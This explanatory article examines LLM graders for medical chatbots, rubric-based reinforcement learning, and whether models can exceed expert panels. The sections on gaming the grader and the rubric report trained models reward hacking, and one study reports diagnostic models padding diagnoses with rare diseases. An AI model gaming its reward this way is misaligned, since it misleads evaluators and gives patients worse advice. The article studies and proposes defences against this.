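
Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check at Alibaba, reported in *ClinConsensus*. Their benchmark contains 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. One group of 90 physicians and another of 45, mostly more senior, both graded 11 models' replies to 250 of the cases, making 82,500 decisions per group. The researchers compared these decisions with those of GPT-5.1, the small model Qwen3-8B, and a copy of Qwen3-8B they had trained on physicians' decisions.

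Other evaluators combine several models into a jury. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) had three models rate answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and had 20 clinicians rate 56 of the same answers. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) had ten models decide whether clinical summaries contained particular facts, then compared their joint verdict with a majority vote of seven physicians.

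| Check | Statistic | Grader with experts | Experts' own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues: GPT-4.1 | Macro-F1 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| Zheng and colleagues: GPT-5.1 | Macro-F1 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Zheng and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, untrained | Macro-F1 | 0.777 | 0.772 |
| Zheng and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' decisions | Macro-F1 | 0.826 | 0.772 |
| Bedi and colleagues: jury of three | ICC | 0.47 | 0.43 |
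| *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*: jury of ten | Kappa | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The graders do better in five of the six rows, but several of these results are weaker than they look. If GPT-4.1 and the physicians passed similar shares of replies, GPT-4.1's macro-F1 of 0.707 corresponds to a kappa of only 0.41, and the physicians' 0.681 to 0.36. HealthBench's physicians also judged replies on the 34 consensus criteria, whereas most of the criteria that Agnoli and colleagues needed to apply are each specific to one conversation.

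The trained version of Qwen3-8B had a different advantage. Zheng and colleagues tested it on replies from models it had not seen in training, but those replies apparently answered the same 250 cases. It had probably learned how these physicians interpreted these criteria. That helps it grade this benchmark, but its results here are little evidence of how well it would grade a new one.

Shah and colleagues checked their grader by having each clinician pick the best and worst of several drafts. A rubric passed only if the best draft's lowest score over three runs was higher than the worst draft's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. Some of the failures may have been early versions that the clinicians later revised. The test removes rubrics on which the grader and the clinician disagree, so the rubrics that passed can't show how often the two disagree. It also compares only the best and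 worst drafts, and a grader that can tell those apart may still misjudge two good ones.

### Why an average is easier to agree with

In the two jury studies, the model faced an easier comparison than the experts did. Averaging reduces random error, so any grader whose judgments correlate with the experts' will agree more closely with their average than with an individual expert.

The size of this effect can be estimated. If single ratings have reliability $r$ and the average of $k$ ratings has reliability $R_k$, one more expert of the same kind should correlate with that average at about

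$$\sqrt{r \, R_k}$$

The counselling experts' reliability is about 0.25, so with nine raters $R_k$ is 0.75 and the result is 0.43. A tenth expert, no better than the others, would seem to agree with the panel far more closely than any two of its members agree with each other.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) warn against this misreading in *What Users Cannot See*. They studied chatbot replies to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. Two annotators with clinical training scored 60 replies on how much each one soothed the user, reframed the situation or endorsed the user's view of it. The researchers then compared two model graders' scores with the annotators' average. The third column below gives a rough estimate from the formula, treating the paper's weighted kappas as correlations.

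| Behaviour | Annotators with each other | One more such annotator with the average | Qwen3.8-Max with the average | Claude Sonnet 5 with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

On reframing, Qwen3.8-Max's apparent lead over the annotators disappears after accounting for the averaging. On endorsing, both models stay ahead even after accounting for it, but their lead is uncertain because the annotators' figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

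Bedi and colleagues compared the jury's average with the clinicians' average, but calculated the clinicians' agreement from pairs of individuals. The jury's 0.47 also has a margin of error from 0.10 to 0.69. On clinical notes alone, the jury scored 0.31 to the clinicians' 0.46. The version of the study published in *Nature Medicine*, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), acknowledges that 0.47 may look modest but stresses that it matches the agreement between human evaluators. BERTScore also scored higher than the clinicians, at 0.44, although it only measures how closely an answer's wording resembles a reference text and cannot check whether the medicine is right.

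As with panel members' own scores, it is fairer to compare both an expert and the model with the average of the other experts.

### A low bar, and easy cases that hide the hard ones

Comparing the grader with one physician at a time avoids the averaging problem, but physicians' agreement can be a low bar. In HealthBench, two physicians judged nearly every case, and they split on 22.5% of them. On a split case, any grader matches exactly one of the two, even if it tosses a coin. Its agreement with physicians therefore depends entirely on the other 77.5%. If $u$ is how often it matches a unanimous pair, it equals the physicians' own raw agreement when

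$$0.775u + 0.225 \times 0.5 = 0.775$$

which gives $u = 0.85$. A grader could contradict both physicians on 15% of the cases they agree about and still look as good as a physician. A third physician would be expected to contradict them just as often, so the grader would deserve the comparison. It would also make a lot of mistakes if the unanimous pairs were right.

When most decisions are easy, a high overall agreement rate can hide a grader's systematic fault on the contested ones. Suppose 800 of 1,000 decisions are clear and 200 are contested, and doctors agree with one another on 98% of the clear ones and 60% of the contested ones, which makes 90.4% overall. A grader that does equally well on the clear decisions but answers "not met" to every contested one might match the doctors on half of those. Its overall agreement would be 88.4%, only two points lower.

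Contested decisions aren't spread evenly among chatbots, so a grading fault like this can change which one ranks first. Zheng and colleagues calculated the physicians' agreement separately for each case. It fell below a macro-F1 of 0.6 in 5% to 7% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The disputed replies were often broadly sensible but left a detail implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. In one case, about a patient with diabetes, chest tightness and near-fainting, the two groups' decisions matched closely on Grok 4.1 Fast's reply (0.92) but not on Claude's (0.25), which made the right points in general terms. A grader that never accepts implied advice would give chatbots that write this way lower scores, even if most doctors would accept the advice.

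Errors that the grader shares with the experts also raise its agreement with them. DeLucia and colleagues encountered an extreme form of this problem when they used GPT-4.1 to apply the physicians' criteria to HealthBench answers and treated the result as the answer key. Other models that applied the same criteria then scored 0.85 to 0.93 at separating complete from incomplete answers, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers left this result out of their main analysis because the scores largely measured agreement with another model.

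### Missing content

Graders are much better at detecting false content in a text than omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured the difference with pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted flaw. In 293 pairs, they had removed a fact that came up in the consultation, and in 202 they had added or altered one. Eight versions of a GPT-based grader scored each note using the consultation transcript. Counting ties as half, they scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission.

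In practice, graders are given one note at a time, which makes the task harder. The two versions that flagged the most omissions caught 40% to 42% of them, but they also flagged 32% of the complete notes. Rewording the prompt, averaging eight runs and using software to optimise the prompt all failed to produce a usable detector. The grader run by Fox's company, Composo, scored 0.52 on omissions, close to chance.

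Fox and colleagues suggest that asking a model whether anything is missing from a note gives it no text to examine. They got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one. One version caught 25% of the omissions with false alarms on 3% of complete notes, and another caught 37% with false alarms on 6%. Both did badly when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

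A good rubric already specifies exactly what the grader should look for. Grading against the criterion "asks what time the tightness ended", for example, should be more reliable than asking a general question about completeness. This helps only with omissions that the doctors thought of in advance, and the planted errors in HealthBench replies showed that the criteria miss many problems.

### Graders from different companies

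The choice of grader can change both the scores and the ranking. In the Alibaba study, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. On a 30-criterion rubric, that is a difference of four or five criteria per reply.

This matters because the headline score in *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than ten criteria. Zheng and colleagues chose ten because physicians' own answers met about that many when other physicians graded them. But GPT-5.1 graded the chatbots' replies, and it was stricter than the physicians. Under its grading, 2,608 replies, nearly a tenth of the total, met eight or nine criteria and so scored zero. Many of these would probably have passed if physicians had graded them. The researchers deliberately used a strict grader to keep the scores conservative, which is reasonable for comparing chatbots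 with one another but not for comparing them with doctors.

The ranking changed less when the physician-trained Qwen3-8B replaced GPT-5.1 as the grader. The order of the 11 chatbots by share of criteria met stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.79), and GPT-5.2 remained first, but Qwen3.5 Plus moved into the top three. Its higher rank may be correct, since the new grader matched the physicians better. The new grader may also favour the writing of related models, because earlier research cited by DeLucia and colleagues found that model graders prefer their own output.

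Fox and colleagues repeated two of their tests with a grader from Google's Gemini family. It was also much worse at catching omissions than at catching other errors, but it caught about 20% of the omissions while raising false alarms on less than 4% of complete notes, which none of the eight GPT-based versions had achieved. The Gemini model also used more computation for reasoning, so the difference may not be due to which company made the model.

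### A minimum check before relying on a grader

Before using a model grader on the chest-tightness replies, the evaluator should have several doctors grade a sample. The evaluator should then report the grader's agreement with the doctors separately for unanimous and contested decisions. For contested decisions, the share the grader marks as met is more informative than its agreement with any one doctor. If the doctors accept half of the replies that only imply the patient needs a same-day visit and the grader accepts none, the evaluator can rewrite the criterion to make clear whether implied advice counts.

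The evaluator should also grade all the replies with a second model from another family, preferably one unrelated to the chatbots being tested. If the two graders rank the chatbots differently, doctors should review the replies that caused the difference before anyone publishes a ranking. Agreement between the graders is less informative. In the emotional-support study, the two graders came from different companies but agreed with each other (0.75 to 0.78) more closely than with the clinical annotators (0.63 to 0.72). They may share tendencies that the annotators don't have, or they may be more consistent than people.

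Finally, the evaluator should plant errors, including omissions, in replies that the doctors have approved. Deleting the advice to call an ambulance should lower a reply's score by three points, because the rubric has a criterion for that advice. If it doesn't, the grader has made a mistake. Changing the 12-hour limit wouldn't test the grader, because the rubric has no criterion for it. Regrading some unaltered replies will show how much scores change by chance.

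The results apply only to replies like those in the sample. Fox and colleagues used planted errors to set cut-offs for flagging a note, but none of the cut-offs carried over to real notes from commercial products. An evaluator should therefore repeat the check for each new kind of chatbot, especially one whose developer has used the grader's scores in training.

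## Training on rubric scores and how models game them

A developer can also use the chest-tightness rubric to train a chatbot by rewarding the answers that score well. Flaws in the rubric or the grader matter more in training than in testing, because training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score well because of a flaw. *Rubric gaming* means raising a rubric score without making the answer better. The model doesn't have to intend this or know that a grader exists.

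### From a score to a reward

The developer starts with a language model, thousands of questions and a rubric for each. *Reinforcement learning* on rubric scores then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 16.
2. A model grader decides which criteria each answer meets.
3. A program converts those decisions into a *reward*, usually a weighted sum of the points.
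4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the reward that also credits an answer for each fault it avoids:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j m_j + \sum_{j:\,w_j<0} |w_j|(1-m_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

The symbols mean the same as in the benchmark score, so $m_j$ is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets. The chest-tightness rubric has weights of 10, 5, 3 and −8, so the denominator is 26. The answer that blamed stress but recommended a doctor today and an ambulance if the tightness returned scored 0.28 as a benchmark answer. As a reward, it earns 10 + 3 points for what it includes and nothing for avoiding the fault:

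$$\frac{10 + 3 + 0}{26} = 0.50$$

The answer that told the user to wait until Monday scores $(5+3+8)/26 = 0.62$. If the model had written only these two answers, the fourth step would make it more likely to give this one.

For any one rubric, the new formula only rescales the score, so it ranks answers in the same order as the benchmark formula. It makes a difference if the developer would otherwise round negative scores up to zero, because that rounding would give an empty answer the same score as one that says only that stress was the cause. Under the new formula, the empty answer scores 8/26, or 0.31, and the false reassurance scores 0.

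### What rubric training gained

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics using reference answers. The best rubric-trained version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on a grader's simple 1-to-10 ratings.

They also trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8% after training on the physicians' own rubrics and 35.9% after training on rubrics that a language model had written from reference answers. Without the reference answers, model-written rubrics gave 32.0%, and simple ratings gave 23.9%. So physicians didn't need to write the criteria, but it helped if the rubric writer had a reference answer.

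GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in these experiments and also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain could come from answers that GPT-4o-mini scores higher than other graders would. This concern applies less to the 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers.

Later work reports higher scores. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model learned from a teacher model before rubric training began, which raised its HealthBench score from 0.58 to 0.67. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model that scored 44.4% on HealthBench Hard, higher than GPT-5.2. These studies used different graders, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

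### Gaming the grader

A model can earn points for criteria that its answers don't meet if the grader makes mistakes. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions from RubricHub, a public collection with rubrics written by language models. They trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same criteria to the same answers, but their decisions didn't affect the training.

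Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits that all three reference models rejected, weighted by points:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{points newly credited but rejected by all three models}}{\text{all points newly credited}}$$

With the weak grader, undeserved credit rose from 39% to 65% of the model's apparent gains on medical questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Models two and four times as large showed the same rise with the weak grader.

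A check before training would have suggested a smaller gap. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader agreed with the majority of the three reference models on 83% of decisions, and the strong grader on 92%. On a separate set of answers that medical experts had marked, the weak grader's macro-F1 was 0.76 and the strong grader's was 0.80. A grader that seems adequate for comparing chatbots can still be a poor source of rewards, because training pushes the model toward answers the grader misjudges.

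The exploitation rate is an imperfect measure. An error-prone grader gives some false new credits even if the model has learned nothing, and the false share of new credits can grow just because the model has run out of real improvements to make. The reference models also agree with the medical experts no more than the strong grader does, so some of the 15% to 21% exploitation measured with the strong grader may reflect errors by the reference models. HealthBench scores give separate evidence of harm. With the weak grader, the model's score rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200, then slipped to 0.28 by step 450, while with the strong grader it reached 0.32 and stayed there.

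Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by the kind of mistake the grader made. The last column applies each kind to the chest-tightness message.

| Grader's mistake | Share | Example from the study | Chest-tightness example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36% | Credits several examples when the criterion required an explanation of at least three | The criterion requires asking when the tightness ended and how long it lasted, and the answer asks only one |
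| Treats something implied as stated | 35% | Credits a recommendation that lacks the required reason | The answer calls chest symptoms "worth taking seriously", and the grader infers advice to see a doctor today |
| Matches the topic but not the exact claim | 29% | Accepts a related concept in place of the required one | The answer says to ring the doctor's office if the tightness returns, and the grader counts this as calling an ambulance |

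Language models sorted the mistakes, so the shares are approximate. The shares were nearly the same for both graders, although the weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes. Rubric writers can prevent many of the mistakes in the first row by following PRBench's rule that each criterion should cover only one point.

Models can also exploit vague matching when the grader has a known diagnosis to compare with. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports models that added rare diseases to every case to increase the chance of a match, or gave diagnoses broad enough to fit many diseases. Its remedy compares each diagnosis with the wrong alternatives that doctors had considered for the same patient, and penalizes the diagnosis as too vague if it also fits most of them.

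### Gaming the rubric

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric doesn't cover that answer's flaws. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this in the model they had trained with the strong grader. The three reference models compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 medical prompts. They rated the trained model's answer better on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but rated the untrained model's answer better on 78.4% when they judged without it.

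The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness from 4.6 to 5.6, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

All these judges were language models, and their instructions may have influenced the result. They had to count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is reasonable for judging medical answers, but it puts the trained model at a disadvantage. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, used the same instructions and then tried another set. One of their trained models beat the untrained model in 14% of comparisons under the first set and 65% under the second. They didn't publish a result under the second set for a model trained on the standard reward, so it isn't clear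 how much of the 78.4% depends on the wording of the instructions.

The reversal was also much weaker when Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model answered HealthBench questions. With ties excluded, judges using the physicians' rubrics preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts, while judges without the rubrics preferred the untrained model on 57%.

### Missing penalties or the weighted sum

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance in the criteria. In a sample of 12,956 RubricHub criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to *presence-based* criteria, which reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to *absence-based* criteria, which reward an answer for avoiding something, such as a false statement. Doctors can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways it could mislead.

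The chest-tightness rubric has the same problem. Its only criterion about what an answer should leave out concerns stress, so the "Monday" answer loses no points for telling the user to wait. Adding the ten-point deduction proposed earlier would lower that answer's reward from 0.62 to 0.44 and raise the other answer's from 0.50 to 0.64.

Training affected the two kinds of criteria as this explanation predicts. The trained model met 42.5% of the presence-based criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the absence-based criteria, down from 51.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 26% to 60%. Answers to the same question that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, though the proportion of false claims was no higher. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They didn't train a model on a more balanced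 rubric to see whether the problem went away.

Ryu and colleagues came close to running that experiment. They had a language model increase the weights on the absence-based criteria, then trained a model with the new weights. The trained model still beat the untrained one in only 8.5% of comparisons, up from 3.1% with the original weights. This counts against the idea that the weights alone caused the problem. It is compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' broader explanation, because a heavier penalty for one fault does not penalize faults that no criterion mentions.

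*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead blames the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for a missed emergency with points for several easy extras. The study trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6% to 32.1% on the criteria written for each conversation, but fell from 54.1% to 26.0% on the consensus criteria, which cover matters such as whether an emergency referral is clear. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that message.

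The researchers then changed how the points were combined while keeping the wording of every criterion:

| Training reward | Score on consensus criteria |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1% |
| Weighted sum | 26.0% |
| Weighted sum, with answers limited to half the length | 27.1% |
| Criteria in groups, with points only for a complete group | 34.9% |
| One overall rating from a grader that reads the whole rubric | 36.7% |

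Combining the rubric points differently recovered about a third of the loss, and shortening the answers recovered almost none. Gunjal and colleagues' best model had also trained on a single overall rating. But most of the loss remained under every reward, so the weighted sum caused at most part of it. A model from another company did the scoring, and a grader related to the one used in training found a smaller loss.

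Rubric training doesn't always make answers worse or longer. In the same study, two judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model's creative writing almost every time. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), the average answer shrank from 683 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 425 after training on human-written rubrics. A short answer can still exploit a shortcut, according to the study.

### Stronger graders and better rubrics

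With the strong grader in place of the weak one, overall quality on medical questions fell by about one point on the seven-point scale instead of 2.3. The strong grader did not fix the gaps in the rubric, so the judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained model. Stronger graders also cost more, and during training the grader must judge every answer on every criterion.

A developer can also make the grader's instructions stricter. The grader in *OPD Before RL* had to quote the text that met each criterion and ignore an answer's own claims to be correct or complete. This should prevent some cases where a grader gives credit for advice that an answer only implies. But the researchers used these instructions to evaluate their models, so their results don't show how well the instructions would work if the grader's scores were used as a training reward.

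Other defences change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fix the rubric's defects before training starts. OnlineRubrics, which Ryu and colleagues tested, revises the rubric during training. At every step, a language model compares the current model's answers with the original model's and adds criteria for differences that the rubric does not cover. If the chest-tightness chatbot began to bury its advice under a list of rare heart conditions, the new criteria could penalise that.

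In Ryu and colleagues' test, revising the rubric this way helped only a little. The trained model beat the untrained one in 10.6% of comparisons on medical questions, up from 3.1%, and its answers were only 5% shorter. New criteria cover faults that have already appeared, and the model can still develop others.

### Hiding part of the rubric during training

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes gaming as overfitting to a single rubric. A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. For example, if opening with a tidy summary always satisfies "well organised", the model will learn to open every answer that way.

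*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the list of criteria less predictable by ignoring a random selection of them at each training step. It calculates the reward from the remaining criteria, always keeping at least three. It ignores the same criteria for all the answers to one question, so their rewards remain comparable. The method needs no extra grading.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regraded Qwen's answers on other benchmarks. The table shows the scores Claude gave. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

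| Criteria hidden | HealthBench Hard, best | HealthBench Hard, late | ResearchQA (science), best | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Hiding criteria slowed the late decline without preventing it, and barely changed the best score on the medical benchmark. Hiding 60% of them was too much, as the late medical score was then slightly lower than with ordinary training. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the model's answers, did worse than no defence. Yang and colleagues think it may have concentrated training on the criteria the model was learning to game.

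Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens the defence. If two criteria both reward a disclaimer and the program independently hides each one 50% of the time, it hides both only 25% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together, so the reward for the disclaimer disappears half the time. This further improved the late scores at every model size tested.

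The medical gain was only two points, and it came from one training run per setting. Yang and colleagues also measured quality by having the stronger model apply rubrics, which detects gaming of the grader better than gaming of the rubric. Hiding criteria at random can't add a missing one, so the chest-tightness rubric would still never penalise the model for telling the user to wait.

### Penalties for length and false claims

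Penalising length is an obvious defence because gamed answers tend to be long, but it can remove useful work along with the padding. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a study outside medicine, penalised long reasoning during rubric training. The model's score on its main test fell from 24.6% to 20.9%, below the 22.8% it had scored before rubric training began. The limit on answer length in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did less harm but didn't restore the clear advice that training had removed.

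Ryu and colleagues penalise unnecessary and false sentences instead. Their reward, called FORK, combines two measures. Coverage, $C$, is the usual weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Precision, $P$, is the share of its sentences that are both true and necessary. A sentence is necessary if it contributes enough to meeting the criteria, and sentences that repeat the same point share the credit for it. In the simplest version, the reward is

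$$R = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

Suppose an answer meets all three positive criteria in the chest-tightness rubric with one true sentence each, then adds one sentence that no criterion covers. Its precision is 3/4 and its reward is 0.86. If it adds seven such sentences instead, its precision falls to 3/10 and its reward to 0.46. A reward for coverage alone would be 1 in both cases.

Ryu and colleagues compared FORK with other rewards on the same medical questions:

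| Training reward | Coverage | Average length in characters | Comparisons won against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 2,432 | Not applicable |
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Weighted sum, plus general criteria against padding and errors | 37.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| A grader's overall preference | 27.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

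Two general criteria had almost no effect, probably because they counted for little next to all the specific ones. FORK kept most of the gain in coverage with answers less than half as long. Rewarding a grader's overall preference led to nearly as many wins in comparisons but a greater loss of coverage.

GPT-5.4 judged the answers, and no clinicians compared them. FORK's win rate is partly a result of the judge's instructions to value accuracy and conciseness, which FORK also rewards. With the alternative instructions, FORK still won 85% of its comparisons, so its lead over the untrained model doesn't depend on that wording.

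A more serious concern is that FORK uses the rubric to determine what is necessary. If the doctors forgot to include "don't drive yourself to hospital", a chatbot that gives this advice gets a lower precision score, whereas a score based on coverage alone would only fail to reward it.

*Baichuan-M3* penalises only false claims. Its developers had noticed that once a model met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to earn the remaining points, and these details were more likely to be wrong. They added a program that splits each answer into claims and searches medical sources for evidence on each. Training with this check reduced the share of claims that the sources contradicted from 4.68% to 2.45%, but lowered the HealthBench score by about one point, from 66.2% to 65.1%.

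Searching for every claim would be too slow, so the program reuses earlier results for claims that seem equivalent. The developers say it can confuse two claims that differ only slightly in dose, and they added a step to reduce the effect of such mistakes. When researchers planted errors to test HealthBench's rubrics, dosage errors were also among those the rubrics detected worst, so a developer should separately test how well the check handles doses.

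### When to stop training

If quality rises and then falls during training, a developer can keep the version from before the fall, but can't find that version using the training grader's score. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak grader, that score kept rising until the end or close to it, long after the reference models' score had peaked.

The researchers found a signal that needs no second grader. At each check, the model writes answers with the rubric in front of it, and the researchers measure how much less likely those answers would be without it. The gap narrows while the model is learning what the rubric rewards. With the weak grader, it stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the reference models' peak. Across three model sizes, the version with the smallest gap scored at most 0.13 percentage points below the best reference score, while the version chosen by the training grader's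 score fell 0.45 to 1.81 points below it.

This signal can show when a model has stopped learning the rubric, but not whether the rubric is a good guide. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that answers can get worse much earlier. In a repeat of its medical training with the weighted sum, the score on the consensus criteria fell from 55.8% to 35.9% within the first 50 steps. A developer who waited for the reference models' score to peak would have stopped too late.

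*Health-SCORE* recommends testing trained models on independent criteria written by people. For the chest-tightness chatbot, the developer could ask some of the ten doctors to write criteria that are kept out of the reward, such as "the advice to see a doctor today appears in the first two sentences". A strong grader could score the model on these criteria about every ten training steps, and the developer could stop training or repair the rubric when that score began to fall.

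## Whether a model can exceed its panel and how to show it

Expert labels usually don't limit how much a model can learn, so a chest-tightness chatbot trained on the ten doctors' answers could become better than the doctors. But when the panel's answers are the only answer key, no test score can show that the chatbot is better.

### What a model learns from imperfect labels

Suppose 1,000 training messages describe much the same situation, and the right answer to all of them is "today". A different doctor labels each message, and each doctor has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong label. About 800 of the labels will be "today", so a model that learns the most common label for messages like these will answer "today" every time. It will be right on all 1,000, about 200 more than the doctors. The doctors' errors cancel out in this way only if the model can recognise which messages are alike and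 has enough of them to learn from.

It doesn't work on errors the doctors share. If they all believe that tightness can wait once it has passed, most of the labels will be "Monday", and collecting more labels will only reinforce the mistake. The knee X-ray classifier learned its collection's labels in this way, and the students who used it learned them too.

Psychologists knew about the first effect long before language models. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple weighted formula to the judgments of 29 clinicians, who were using personality-test profiles to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Although it had learned only from the clinicians, the formula's answers correlated with the patients' actual diagnoses at 0.31 on average, against 0.28 for the clinicians. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) cite this work in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* as evidence that a model trained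 to mimic experts can beat them on new cases. But the gain was small. Robyn Dawes reported in 1979 that a formula fitted to the true diagnoses reached 0.46 on the same problem, so copying the clinicians missed most of the available improvement.

Chignell, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Mastery Lifecycle*, attribute such results mainly to consistency. A person's judgments vary with mood, illness and forgetfulness, while a formula treats the same facts the same way each time. They add that experts sometimes depart from their usual pattern because they have noticed something real about an unusual case. If most of the variation is of that kind, removing it makes the model worse than the experts it learned from.

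In 2018 Guan and colleagues at Google trained a network to predict each doctor's grade for an eye photograph, then learned how much weight to give each doctor. This worked better than training on the doctors' combined opinion, because it used the information about which doctor gave which grade. They also trained a network to read handwritten digits using labels that were randomly wrong about half the time, and it misread only around 2% of new digits.

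Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked in 2023 whether a weak teacher could train a much stronger student. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. When training also rewarded GPT-4 for keeping its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks, though the method did much less well at predicting which replies people prefer. In 2024, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved that, in a simplified setting, the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with the teacher's labels. The student improves because it fails to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. These results don't establish that a chatbot would fail to reproduce doctors' mistakes, since people's errors may be easier to learn than a small model's.

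A modern chatbot also learns from textbooks, journals and other sources before it sees any panel's labels, so its training may already include facts that contradict an error the panel shares. Training on the panel's answers can still teach it to repeat that error.

### What a perfect model would score

Suppose the answer key to a yes-or-no test is the majority vote of three experts, each right 80% of the time with independent errors. The key is then right 89.6% of the time. A perfect model scores only 89.6%, because it disagrees with the key wherever the key is wrong, while a model that reproduces every majority answer, including the mistakes, scores 100%.

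For a model whose errors are independent of the panel's, the expected score $s$ depends on the key's accuracy $q$ and the model's accuracy $a$:

$$s = qa + (1-q)(1-a)$$

The first term covers the questions on which both are right, and the second those on which both are wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time should therefore score

$$0.896 \times 0.95 + 0.104 \times 0.05 = 0.856$$

| Model | True accuracy | Score against the key |
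|---|---|---|
| Copy of the panel | 89.6% | 100% |
| Shares half of the panel's mistakes | 90% | 90.0% |
| Perfect | 100% | 89.6% |
| Independent errors | 95% | 85.6% |
| One more expert like the three | 80% | 73.8% |

Among the last three rows, the test still puts the models in the right order. It only shrinks the gaps, by about a fifth. The trouble comes from the second row. That model is wrong on one question in ten, but half of the panel's mistakes are also its own, and this lifts it just above a model that is never wrong. Any score above 89.6% on this test requires agreeing with the panel on some questions that the panel got wrong. (Unlike the attainable score against a freshly drawn panel, this limit concerns the truth of the key, so it remains even if every expert would repeat the same answers.)

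Judged against pathology, the AI system did better than the vote of seven radiologists, at least on the 100 lung cancer X-rays. But an answer key based on that vote counted the extra cancers the system found as false alarms.

### Certifying a model without knowing the truth

Xu and colleagues looked for a way to show that a classifier is more accurate than its human annotators when nobody has the true labels. Their method puts an upper limit on the annotators' accuracy and a lower limit on the classifier's. If the classifier's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the classifier is more accurate.

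The upper limit comes from how often the annotators agree with one another. Two annotators agree whenever both are right, and sometimes when both are wrong, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues then assume that correct answers go together: if one annotator is right about a case, another is at least as likely to be right about it as usual. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. For two annotators of equal accuracy $a$,

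$$\text{agreement} \ge a^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a \le \sqrt{\text{agreement}}$$

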